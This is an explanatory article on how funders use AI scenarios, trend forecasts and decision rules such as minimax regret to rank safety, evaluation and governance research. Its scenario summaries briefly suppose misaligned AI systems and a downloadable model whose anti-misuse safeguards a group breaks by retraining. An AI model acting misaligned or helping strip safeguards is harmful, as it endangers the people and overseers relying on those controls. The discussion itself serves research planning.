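# Setting AI research priorities with scenarios and trend forecasts, and the limits of both

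## What are scenarios and trend forecasts, and why are they used to choose AI research?

Funders, laboratories and governments use scenarios and trend forecasts to think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) when they decide which research to support. In scenario work, they imagine several futures and ask how a plan would fare in each. To make a trend forecast, they measure how fast something has grown and extend the curve. They use both methods mainly to choose among lines of research in AI safety (keeping AI systems under control), evaluation (measuring what the systems can do) and governance (the rules for their use).

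Choosing AI research is hard because research takes time and nobody knows how long it will be before AI systems can do most human work. Suppose a foundation must decide this year which of two projects to fund. A testing project would check existing AI models for dangerous abilities and report within months. A training project would build up a new group of researchers to study how such models reach their decisions, and might need eight years to produce anything usable. If AI systems that can do most human work arrive in three years, the training project will finish too late. If they arrive in 25 and the foundation chose testing, its results will be long out of date, and it will have passed up a training project that had plenty of time to produce results.

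The advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The review, which language models drafted and researchers at the policy institute RAND directed and checked, covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It recommends a long list of research investments but concedes that many would not mature in time to be useful if the shortest credible estimates are right. Those estimates, some from the heads of leading AI companies, put AGI one to four years away. Other experts in the review expect it in the 2050s or later.

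### The basic terms

A *scenario* is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans and don't need to assign them probabilities. For example, the economist Anton Korinek wrote three: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, uses his work as an illustration.

A *forecast* is a statement about the future with a probability or range that someone can later score. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the institute's standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. In spring 2026, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

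*Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it forward. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Extending that trend two more years gives a 16-fold rise at the lower rate and a 36-fold rise at the higher rate.

Such work very often uses two measures of AI ability. The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A *capability index* combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its Epoch Capabilities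 Index from 41 benchmarks, so users can compare models released far apart, even when the older tests have become too easy for the newer models.

*Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a named level of capability, such as Korinek's five and 20 years. *Deep uncertainty* means that people cannot agree on how to model a problem, how likely each outcome is, or how good each outcome would be. Researchers disagree about all three for AGI. They dispute whether bigger versions of current systems will ever reach it, and their estimates of when it will arrive are decades apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also found disagreement among 2,778 researchers about whether faster progress would be good for humanity.

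### What each method lacks

Extending a trend gives a rate of change, which can be used to estimate when a given level will be reached. This assumes that whatever produced the past measurements will keep operating. Sarma and colleagues point out that the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A scenario can include either, or a credit squeeze that stops the building of data centres. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) argues that the strength of scenario planning is that planners go beyond known trends to uncertainties they do not yet fully understand.

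A scenario doesn't show how likely it is, and a detailed one can be more persuasive than it should be. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%, even though each step looks likely on its own.

Trend forecasts and scenarios work fairly well together. Sarma and colleagues describe two ways of continuing the time-horizon trend. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate AI agents could do week-long tasks by the late 2020s. If a more recent acceleration persisted, they could do so in late 2026 or early 2027. A scenario writer can start from either measured pace and ask what else would be true if AI agents did a week's work unaided, and which research the foundation would wish it had started earlier.

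Scenarios also help forecasters choose which questions to answer. Convergence Analysis argues that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most strategies work in some and fail in others. Planners then need to know which group of scenarios is more likely, which forecasters can try to estimate. Sarma and colleagues go further, arguing that planners should use forecasts mainly to structure scenarios. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

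That advice is sensible for deciding what to prepare for, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend. A foundation with a fixed budget and six scenarios still has to divide the money among them, and any division implies a view of how likely each one is, even if no one writes it down.

### Where the methods came from

Scenario planning began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Kahn used them to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, and he attached no probabilities because he meant them as hypothetical plots. He later advised, in Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, that scenarios should be plausible but not limited to the most probable cases, since many real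 events seem plausible only because they happened. The oil company Shell took up the approach around 1971. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland wrote stories about how the business world around Shell might develop, and according to Harvard Business Review (2013), they and their colleagues had to some extent envisioned the oil crises that followed. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, justified the approach by arguing that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that their errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous from the early 1970s. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) reports a sharper version of his complaint, that forecasts tend to be wrong when people need them most.

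The best-known trend forecast in technology is that of Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, who saw the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. The trend held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, partly because chip makers adopted it as a target. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil applied this trend to AI, arguing that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the estimated computing capacity of the brain. In hindsight, Sarma and colleagues write, algorithms, data and training methods appear to matter independently of hardware. So a hardware trend can hold for decades and still be a poor guide to when AI will reach human level. AI researchers and investors now most closely watch METR's chart of time horizons, which plots the performance of AI systems rather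 than hardware.

### Why AI strains both

AI changes faster than most things people plan for. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's measurements, in which GPT-4 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in under three years. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

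Forecasts become outdated quickly under these conditions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The rate of change can itself change, which is a bigger problem for anyone extrapolating a trend. METR spent August to October 2026 inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate covers one company and one kind of task. But if the whole field doubled its speed and kept it, progress that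 the foundation had expected to take ten years would take five, and its eight-year training project would finish three years late instead of just in time.

Scenario writers also have trouble keeping up. While Sarma and colleagues were drafting, four companies released major new models within 25 days. The *International AI Safety Report* issued two interim updates in 2025 because capabilities were advancing too fast for its yearly schedule.

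Forecasters of AGI also have no results to learn from. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but AGI would arrive only once, and as Sarma and colleagues observe, no one can score a forecast of its arrival until then. Forecasters can build a record on short, well-specified questions about AI, but whether that skill carries over to AGI is unknown. They also lack base rates, the frequencies of similar past events from which a forecaster normally starts. As Convergence Analysis points out, nobody can count how often humanity has come safely through the arrival of transformative AI. Scenario writers avoid the scoring problem only because they claim less. They too have no past arrival of AGI to compare their stories with, much as Kahn had no nuclear war between superpowers to compare with his.

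### How definitions move the dates

Published timelines often answer different questions. The table sets out four.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Median date | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | AI researchers, autumn 2023 (Grace and colleagues) |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 2116 | AI researchers, autumn 2023 (Grace and colleagues) |
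| AGI, panel definition | A commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | AI experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| AGI, Metaculus definition | A system meets criteria that the forecasting site Metaculus fixed in advance, a lower bar than many definitions | About 2033 | Users of the site, early 2026 (Sarma and colleagues) |

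The panel's middle estimate of 2050 is conditional on most panel members agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that condition, the year by which the chance reaches 50% would be later, probably between 2050 and 2065.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is the strangest result in the table, because both dates come from one survey and the two milestones are nearly the same. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well. The survey's wording does not support this explanation, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

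Grace and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions produced the gap, which also exceeded 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They offer other possible explanations too. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have taken adoption into account despite the instruction not to.

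Forecasts of the same milestone can change with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and the combined answer was 17 years away. They asked others for the probability that it would arrive by certain years, and those answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away.

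A funder should therefore be wary of basing a plan on any single date. Changes over time are more informative, as long as the question stays the same. The combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two phrasings, but it still looks real, because even the later of the two 2023 answers (34 years) was sooner than the combined 2022 answer (37 years).

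### Capability, deployment and societal change

Forecasters sometimes disagree about dates because they are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability existence* comes when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when that ability becomes part of widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation onset* comes when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

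It is unclear how far apart the stages will be. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. Very capable AI might also shorten the gaps by helping companies put it to use.

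Each stage sets a different deadline for research. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so methods for detecting that ability have to be ready before the capability existence stage. Researchers who study how displaced workers find new jobs can learn from the early effects of deployment, although Sarma and colleagues warn that governments need years to prepare the programmes those workers would rely on. The detection deadline is also harder to see coming, because the capability first appears inside companies. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026, but Anthropic still removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

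## How are AI scenarios built, and how do research priorities follow from them?

Teams that build AI scenarios mostly follow the same steps. They choose the decision that the scenarios should inform, list the forces that could affect it, keep the few that are most uncertain and most important, combine these into possible worlds, and write a story about each. A research funder then has to work out what people in each story would need to know or have. *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a good example because the centre also published a detailed account of how it made the five scenarios.

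### Choosing and combining the driving forces

The decision comes first because it determines which forces are worth including. Centre for Future Generations wrote for policymakers and began with 25 "parameters" that could change major choices about AI policy, investment or research. One was whether at least half of Americans perceive AI systems as conscious. The foundation choosing between the testing project and the eight-year training project could ignore that parameter, but it would have to consider whether AI will soon automate AI research, because that affects how much time the foundation has.

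A funder's scenarios should also leave out the decision they are meant to inform. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), a set of five scenarios for British policymakers, excludes any intervention by the UK government so that departments can try different policies in the same scenario. If a foundation's scenario already includes reliable tests for dangerous abilities, the foundation can't use it to decide whether to fund those tests.

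The Centre for Future Generations cut its 25 parameters to nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped chip shortages because they matter mainly by delaying automated AI research, which was already on the list, and job losses because they largely follow from how autonomous AI systems become. It then turned each remaining parameter into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, and a developer counts as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

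Nine yes-or-no questions give 2^9, or 512, combinations of answers. Researchers at the centre looked at the answers in pairs and threes, discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. Twenty experts, chosen to exclude people working directly for AI companies, commented on the drafts.

Discarding some combinations raised the share of scenarios that include automated AI research. The researchers ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without it. They also ruled out worlds with neither automated AI research nor a dependable alignment method (a way to make AI systems share their developers' goals), reasoning that misaligned systems would be less dangerous there. Half of the original 512 combinations include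 automated research. Applied strictly, the two rules remove 192 combinations from the other half, so 256 of the remaining 320, or 80%, include it. This share does not measure how likely automated research is, but a funder who counts how many scenarios call for a given project could easily treat it as a probability.

The researchers also left out a future in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They did so because misuse was more relevant to policy and they wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because they thought this future unlikely. A funder who relied on the set would not consider what research such openness might make possible.

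The British Government Office for Science narrowed down its scenarios in a similar way. For its first set, written in 2023, it used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 update added a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from adoption, because companies might use AI widely without replacing many workers. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which would allow 15,625 combinations, but the office still wrote only five scenarios.

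Convergence Analysis also wants to vary many parameters. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which explains the approach of the group's AI Clarity programme, describes methods that generate futures from "strategic parameters". Every additional yes-or-no parameter doubles the number of combinations, so 20 of them would give more than a million. Nobody can write that many stories, so planners would have to judge most combinations from a brief description or by a rule. They might find futures no one would have imagined, but they would lose the sequence of events, which often reveals missing research.

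### Turning combinations into stories

The Centre for Future Generations summarises the nine parameters in two questions. The first is whether automated research will bring fast progress towards general-purpose AI agents or progress will be gradual, and the second is whether a single dominant actor will control advanced AI or several will compete. These questions give only four combinations, so the five scenarios also differ in other ways, and each has two endings. The last column of the table suggests an illustrative research need for each scenario and is not the centre's own list.

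| Scenario | What happens | Research that people in it would want |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data and money run short and progress stalls; in one ending, hackers exploit a freely downloadable model | Safeguards that survive malicious retraining |
| Big AI | A few companies run capable AI agents; in one ending, even governments can't challenge them | Ways for outsiders to audit closed models |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows training; in one ending, competition erodes a pause | Ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement |
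| Arms Race | The US and China compete through state-backed projects; in one ending, China invades Taiwan | Protection of models against theft and sabotage |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | Alignment methods that work when people can no longer judge a system's output |

Plateau shows how a scenario can lead to a research need and a deadline for meeting it. By late 2026, AI progress has levelled off. A leading company, FrontierAI, then makes a last attempt to advance, using five times more computing power than any public model to date. In the ending "A bright winter", the new system is only slightly better, and people have years to adapt to cheap but limited AI. In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds, and four months later a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, with safeguards designed to resist malicious retraining. A research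 group breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and uncensored copies help hackers overwhelm small companies and local governments.

No one can recall a model once copies are online. Tests of whether safeguards survive retraining are therefore most useful before the release in the autumn of 2027, and a project that takes a few months could finish in time. An eight-year training project begun in 2026 would finish in 2034, far too late for the attacks but perhaps soon enough in the slower world of "A bright winter".

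These dates already need revising, because progress did not level off in 2026 and METR found Anthropic's models improving faster than before. The scenario can still be useful, since a slowdown could come later, as it does after 2028 in "Slow Burn", one of the British scenarios. But a funder who moves the slowdown also has to recalculate the research deadlines.

### Writing one path, period by period

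In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote one detailed scenario instead of a varied set. They began with the period up to mid-2025, asked what would follow, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. After completing an ending in which AI companies race ahead, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people.

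AI 2027 aimed for predictive accuracy. The team set the story in 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios and chose them partly for their variety.

Writing a scenario in chronological order forces authors to explain how each stage leads to the next. A grid of combinations can include an international treaty without anyone asking who would negotiate it or how the parties would catch cheats. A single path covers only one future, however, and a mistake in an early period affects all the later ones. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, calls anchoring too much on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing it. It recommends policies that would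 also work in many other plausible worlds.

### How a story about a pause raised a research priority

In its next scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. Each country would have reason to suspect the other of cheating, so a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify what was happening in each other's data centres. While drafting the scenario, the team found that much of this technology did not exist. They revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it, named after Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. They also moved verification up their list of real-world policy priorities.

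The central proposal of the finished scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is Plan A, which includes a US–China deal in 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, from July 2026, Scott Alexander estimated that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. To be sure of having it by the start of 2029, developers would need to begin by the start of 2027. Alexander had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. He co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the writing to *AI 2040*, so his recommendation isn't independent support for prioritising this technology, but it shows that an idea from a scenario can affect where money goes.

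*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, reports that the verification tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026. A treaty to pause training could probably still go ahead without them if countries shut down data centres and used inspectors and satellites to check. The tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make an agreement much cheaper.

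Verification research is worth less if governments never want a treaty that uses it. *AI 2040* assumes that American leaders make good decisions throughout, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. If that assumption fails, the verification technology may go largely unused. But David argues that having the tools closer to ready would make a treaty more likely as well as less costly.

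People who don't endorse the scenario also support this priority. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose developing verification technology faster. One of their criteria is that a measure must cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want governments to be able to slow it if necessary.

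### What *AI 2040* adds

*AI 2027* was a forecast in story form. *AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) don't expect governments to adopt Plan A, the deal it recommends, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did. According to their announcement, the deal in the story delays superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) from 2030 to 2040. They also compare Plan A with four other ways the US could respond.

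This kind of scenario produces a long list of research questions, because writing one requires working out how each policy would operate. Larsen (2026) published such a list in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* the day after Plan A was released, but warned that many of the projects matter only in a world that has slowed AI massively. One example is research into the details of a trading scheme for limiting the number of robots. This research has little value to a funder who doubts that governments will restrain industrial growth.

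Other projects on AI Futures Project's list depend much less on Plan A. One would improve estimates of how far AI progress slows when researchers have less computing power. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow an AI-driven acceleration sixfold, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Anyone considering limits on computing power needs a figure like this, whether or not the US and China reach an agreement.

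Working through a scenario can also lower a research priority. Research on retraining displaced workers assumes that they will have other jobs to move into. The AI Futures Project essay describes a world where AI has automated all knowledge work. Office workers might turn to manual jobs, but automated researchers could then solve robotics and take those jobs as well. Retraining research would lose much of its value in that world, but it would keep its value in "Augmented Growth", one of the British scenarios, where humans remain involved in most tasks and many new roles appear.

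Few research projects are meant to change the outcome of a whole scenario, so it would be unfair to reject one because the ending is the same without it. For modest proposals, the essay suggests finding a scenario in which the proposal does matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the main scenario had to be changed to reach it. The eight-year training project would finish too late in *AI 2027*, but in time if governments delayed superintelligence until 2040 or if progress stalled for technical reasons. A foundation that funds it is therefore betting on a long delay, and should be able to say what it thinks would cause one.

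### Research agendas that state their assumptions

A research agenda can state the assumptions about the future it relies on without telling a story. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) lists five assumptions about how AI will develop. If one turns out to be false, some of the research becomes less useful.

| Assumption | Research that loses value if it is false |
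|---|---|
| The current approach to building AI, which trains large neural networks, will continue | Work on the inner workings and training of these networks |
| AI abilities will not stop at the human level | Methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot check unaided |
| Timelines are uncertain, and very capable AI could arrive by 2030 | Quick safety measures for current systems, compared with slower fundamental research |
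| AI may speed up AI research, and so its own progress | Work on using AI to do safety research fast enough to keep up |
| Abilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase | Experiments on today's models meant to reveal problems in the next ones |

If AI doesn't speed up its own development, safety researchers have more time, and most of their other work remains useful. But if progress isn't smooth, they lose their early warning and may find out only when a new model behaves unlike the ones they tested. A funder who mostly supports experiments on current models should therefore set aside some money for protections that would still work after a sudden jump, such as tight restrictions on what a new model can access.

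In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), an early statement of its strategy, Anthropic divided its work among three scenarios instead of assuming one. In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are largely sufficient, so research on misuse and AI's social effects matters most. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, so new alignment methods are most valuable. In the pessimistic scenario, researchers cannot make very advanced AI safe, so their most useful work is producing evidence strong enough to persuade others not to build it.

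Better alignment methods lose most of their value in the pessimistic case, and could do harm by making a dangerous system look safe. Research that demonstrates hidden dangers loses value in the optimistic case. Tests for dangerous behaviour are useful in all three cases because they help show which one is real. But the cases differ only in how hard it is to make AI safe, so a funder would still need to consider each one with both short and long timelines to judge whether a project will finish in time.

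Unstated assumptions also affect priorities. When RAND ran exercises on AGI in 2024, the players' recommendations varied with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they assumed. Organisers would learn more by running the exercise several times with different definitions and lead times, and seeing which recommendations recur, than by fixing both before play begins.

### Priorities from expert agreement

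Some research priorities do not come from scenarios. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) grew out of a conference that brought together AI scientists from different parts of the world to identify and combine priorities in safety research. Its list covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control systems once they are in use.

Scientists who disagree about when or whether AGI will arrive can still agree that all three areas need work. Rival countries and companies can support the list more easily because they don't have to accept the same picture of the future. But this broad agreement also makes the list less useful for dividing a fixed budget. *The Singapore Consensus* calls for faster investment so that research can keep pace with commercially driven growth in AI's abilities, but a funder can't use agreement that a topic matters to decide which topics to drop if that growth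 slows, or which results must be ready by 2028. To decide, the funder could ask who would be worse off without research on each topic in the Plateau and Take-off scenarios.

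## What makes a research priority robust, and how can that be tested?

A research priority is robust if it does acceptably well in every scenario a funder considers, even if it is best in none. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term planning, uses a relative standard, under which a robust strategy does reasonably well compared with its alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. A relative standard is useful because in some futures no available choice would have helped much, so a poor result there is no reason to choose differently.

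"Reasonably well" is still vague. A funder can make it exact with a decision rule, though different rules sometimes favour different projects.

### Three decision rules

Suppose a foundation can afford one of three programmes. Programme A would develop safeguards for present AI systems. Programme B would pay for foundational theory, meaning principles that should hold for any advanced AI. Programme C would build evaluation capacity by funding a permanent team to write new tests as models change. The foundation scores how much good each would do if AGI arrives within a few years (short timelines) and if it takes decades (long timelines).

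| Programme | Payoff, short timelines | Payoff, long timelines | Regret, short | Regret, long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safeguards for present systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B: foundational theory | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C: evaluation capacity | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

To find a programme's *expected value*, the foundation multiplies each payoff by the probability of that future and adds the results. If short timelines have probability p, A is worth 10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 7p. B is worth 10 − 9p, and C is worth 7 whatever p is. C beats B when p is above 1/3 and beats A when p is below 4/7. The foundation should therefore fund C if it puts the chance of short timelines between about 33% and 57%, A if it puts the chance higher, and B if it puts it lower.

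*Maximin* needs no probabilities. The foundation compares the worst payoff of each programme (3 for A, 1 for B, 7 for C) and picks C, whose worst payoff is highest.

*Minimax regret* doesn't need probabilities either. Regret is the best payoff available in a given future minus the payoff of the programme the foundation chose. If the foundation funds B and timelines turn out short, its regret is 10 − 1 = 9, because A would have scored 10. Under this rule, the foundation picks the programme whose largest regret across the futures is smallest, which is again C.

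Suppose the foundation adds a future in which AGI arrives within months and all three programmes score 0. Every programme now has a worst payoff of 0, so maximin can no longer distinguish between them. Their regret in that future is also 0, so the ranking by minimax regret doesn't change. Minimax regret is therefore more useful for AI, where some credible futures leave no time for any research to matter.

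Minimax regret also works with poor estimates. C's payoff could fall from 7 to just above 3 in both futures and its largest regret would still be smaller than A's. If the two futures are equally likely, C no longer has the highest expected value once its payoff drops below 6.5, and few funders can score proposed research precisely enough to tell a 6 from a 7.

However, the statistician L. J. Savage, who proposed the rule, saw it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about probabilities but sure that some option's largest loss is acceptably small. Lempert and colleagues list several problems he identified, including that the rule often gives no simple ordering of the options. For example, suppose someone proposes a crash programme, D, that would score 18 under short timelines and 0 under long ones. The largest regrets become 8 for A, 17 for B, 11 for C and 10 for D. The foundation would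 now switch from C to A because of a programme it isn't going to fund. Under expected value, D never affects how A and C compare.

### A future missing from the list

We now drop D and add a third future, a change of paradigm, in which developers replace today's neural networks with a very different kind of AI. Safeguards and tests made for the old systems are nearly useless, but general theory still applies. The payoffs are 1 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C.

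| Programme | Regret, short timelines | Regret, long timelines | Regret, change of paradigm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safeguards for present systems | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| B: foundational theory | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| C: evaluation capacity | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

C falls from best to worst, although the team, its budget and its usefulness in the other two futures have not changed. It also comes last under maximin, because its worst payoff is 0, compared with 1 for A and B. A priority is therefore robust only relative to the futures someone has considered, and a funder who calls a project robust should be able to list those futures.

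This result is a problem for anyone who relies on a short set of published scenarios. A project that does well in all five of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios could still do badly in the future the centre left out, in which models are freely available and there is no large-scale misuse.

Lempert and colleagues think the main source of error in this kind of analysis is considering too narrow a range of futures. They advise planners to include doubtful futures at the start and remove them later if they prove implausible. But if planners then apply minimax regret mechanically, they will run into another of Savage's problems, which is that the rule can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. It would rank C last even if a change of paradigm had a one-in-a-million chance. If short and long timelines are equally likely, C has the highest expected value until the probability of a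 change of paradigm reaches about 13%, when B overtakes it. The foundation therefore only needs to decide whether the chance is clearly above or below 13%, without estimating it precisely.

### Proposing a plan and trying to break it

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed *robust decision making* for problems with far more than three futures. Planners propose a plan, run it through many futures on a computer, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and start again. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California did this with RAND's help.

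The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 2005 plan called for using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. RAND built a computer model and tested the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency defined failure as a total cost at least 20% above its original best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases.

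RAND then looked for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in how much of it soaked into the region's aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. The plan did reasonably well unless all three occurred.

A revised plan kept the same early investments but had the agency check every five years whether demand was outrunning supply, and act when the gap passed a set limit. This reduced the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose this version with extra recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures. A more ambitious plan would have removed almost all of them but would have been harder to carry out. The chosen plan fails in one case out of eight, but this doesn't mean it has a 12.5% chance of failure, because the cases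 cover a range of assumptions with no estimate of how likely each one is.

In their 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues tested and revised a policy over several rounds. They wanted a policy for the first years of the century that would still look sensible at the century's end, whether people judged it by the welfare of rich countries or of the whole world, and with or without extra weight on the environment. They first tried slightly speeding up the rate at which economies reduce pollution per unit of output. This looked good until they searched more widely and found many futures in which it did badly by the environmental measures or for poorer countries. No fixed speed-up worked in every future, so they tried setting milestones and adjusting each year to meet them. That failed in some futures too, so they added a "safety valve" that relaxes the effort if it becomes too expensive. The policy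 with the safety valve did well in nearly all the futures they tried.

The revised policy still failed in a few futures. The analysts then stopped revising it and asked how probable those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. Probabilities come in at the end, when only a few uncertainties are left, so people who disagree about most of the future can see which disagreements affect the decision.

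A 2007 debate in the US Congress, which ended with the renewal of a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, shows why this helps. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 factors and found that two did most to determine whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay for none, and concluded that the guarantee would be costly. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

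The foundation could put its three programmes through the same cycle. It has found that C fails if the paradigm changes, so it might require the evaluation team to spend part of its budget on testing unfamiliar kinds of AI. Suppose C's payoffs become 6, 6 and 4. Its regrets are then 4, 4 and 6, so its largest regret is 6, well below the 9 of A or B. C would do slightly worse in the futures it was designed for, but much better in the one where it had been useless.

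The foundation has nothing like RAND's water model. Hydrologists know roughly how rainfall affects an aquifer, but nobody has a tested model of how a research grant affects the safety of AI systems a decade later. Robust decision making doesn't require a model that predicts the future, and Lempert and colleagues allow even a simple look-up table in its place. A funder can therefore run the method on a spreadsheet of guesses to find out which ones decide the outcome, though the method can't test whether the guesses are right.

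### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

When a plan fails in hundreds of simulated futures, planners can use *scenario discovery*, a set of statistical methods, to produce a short description of those failures. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* that the method defines a scenario as a set of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. The scenarios therefore come from testing the plan, whereas in ordinary scenario planning people write them before the test.

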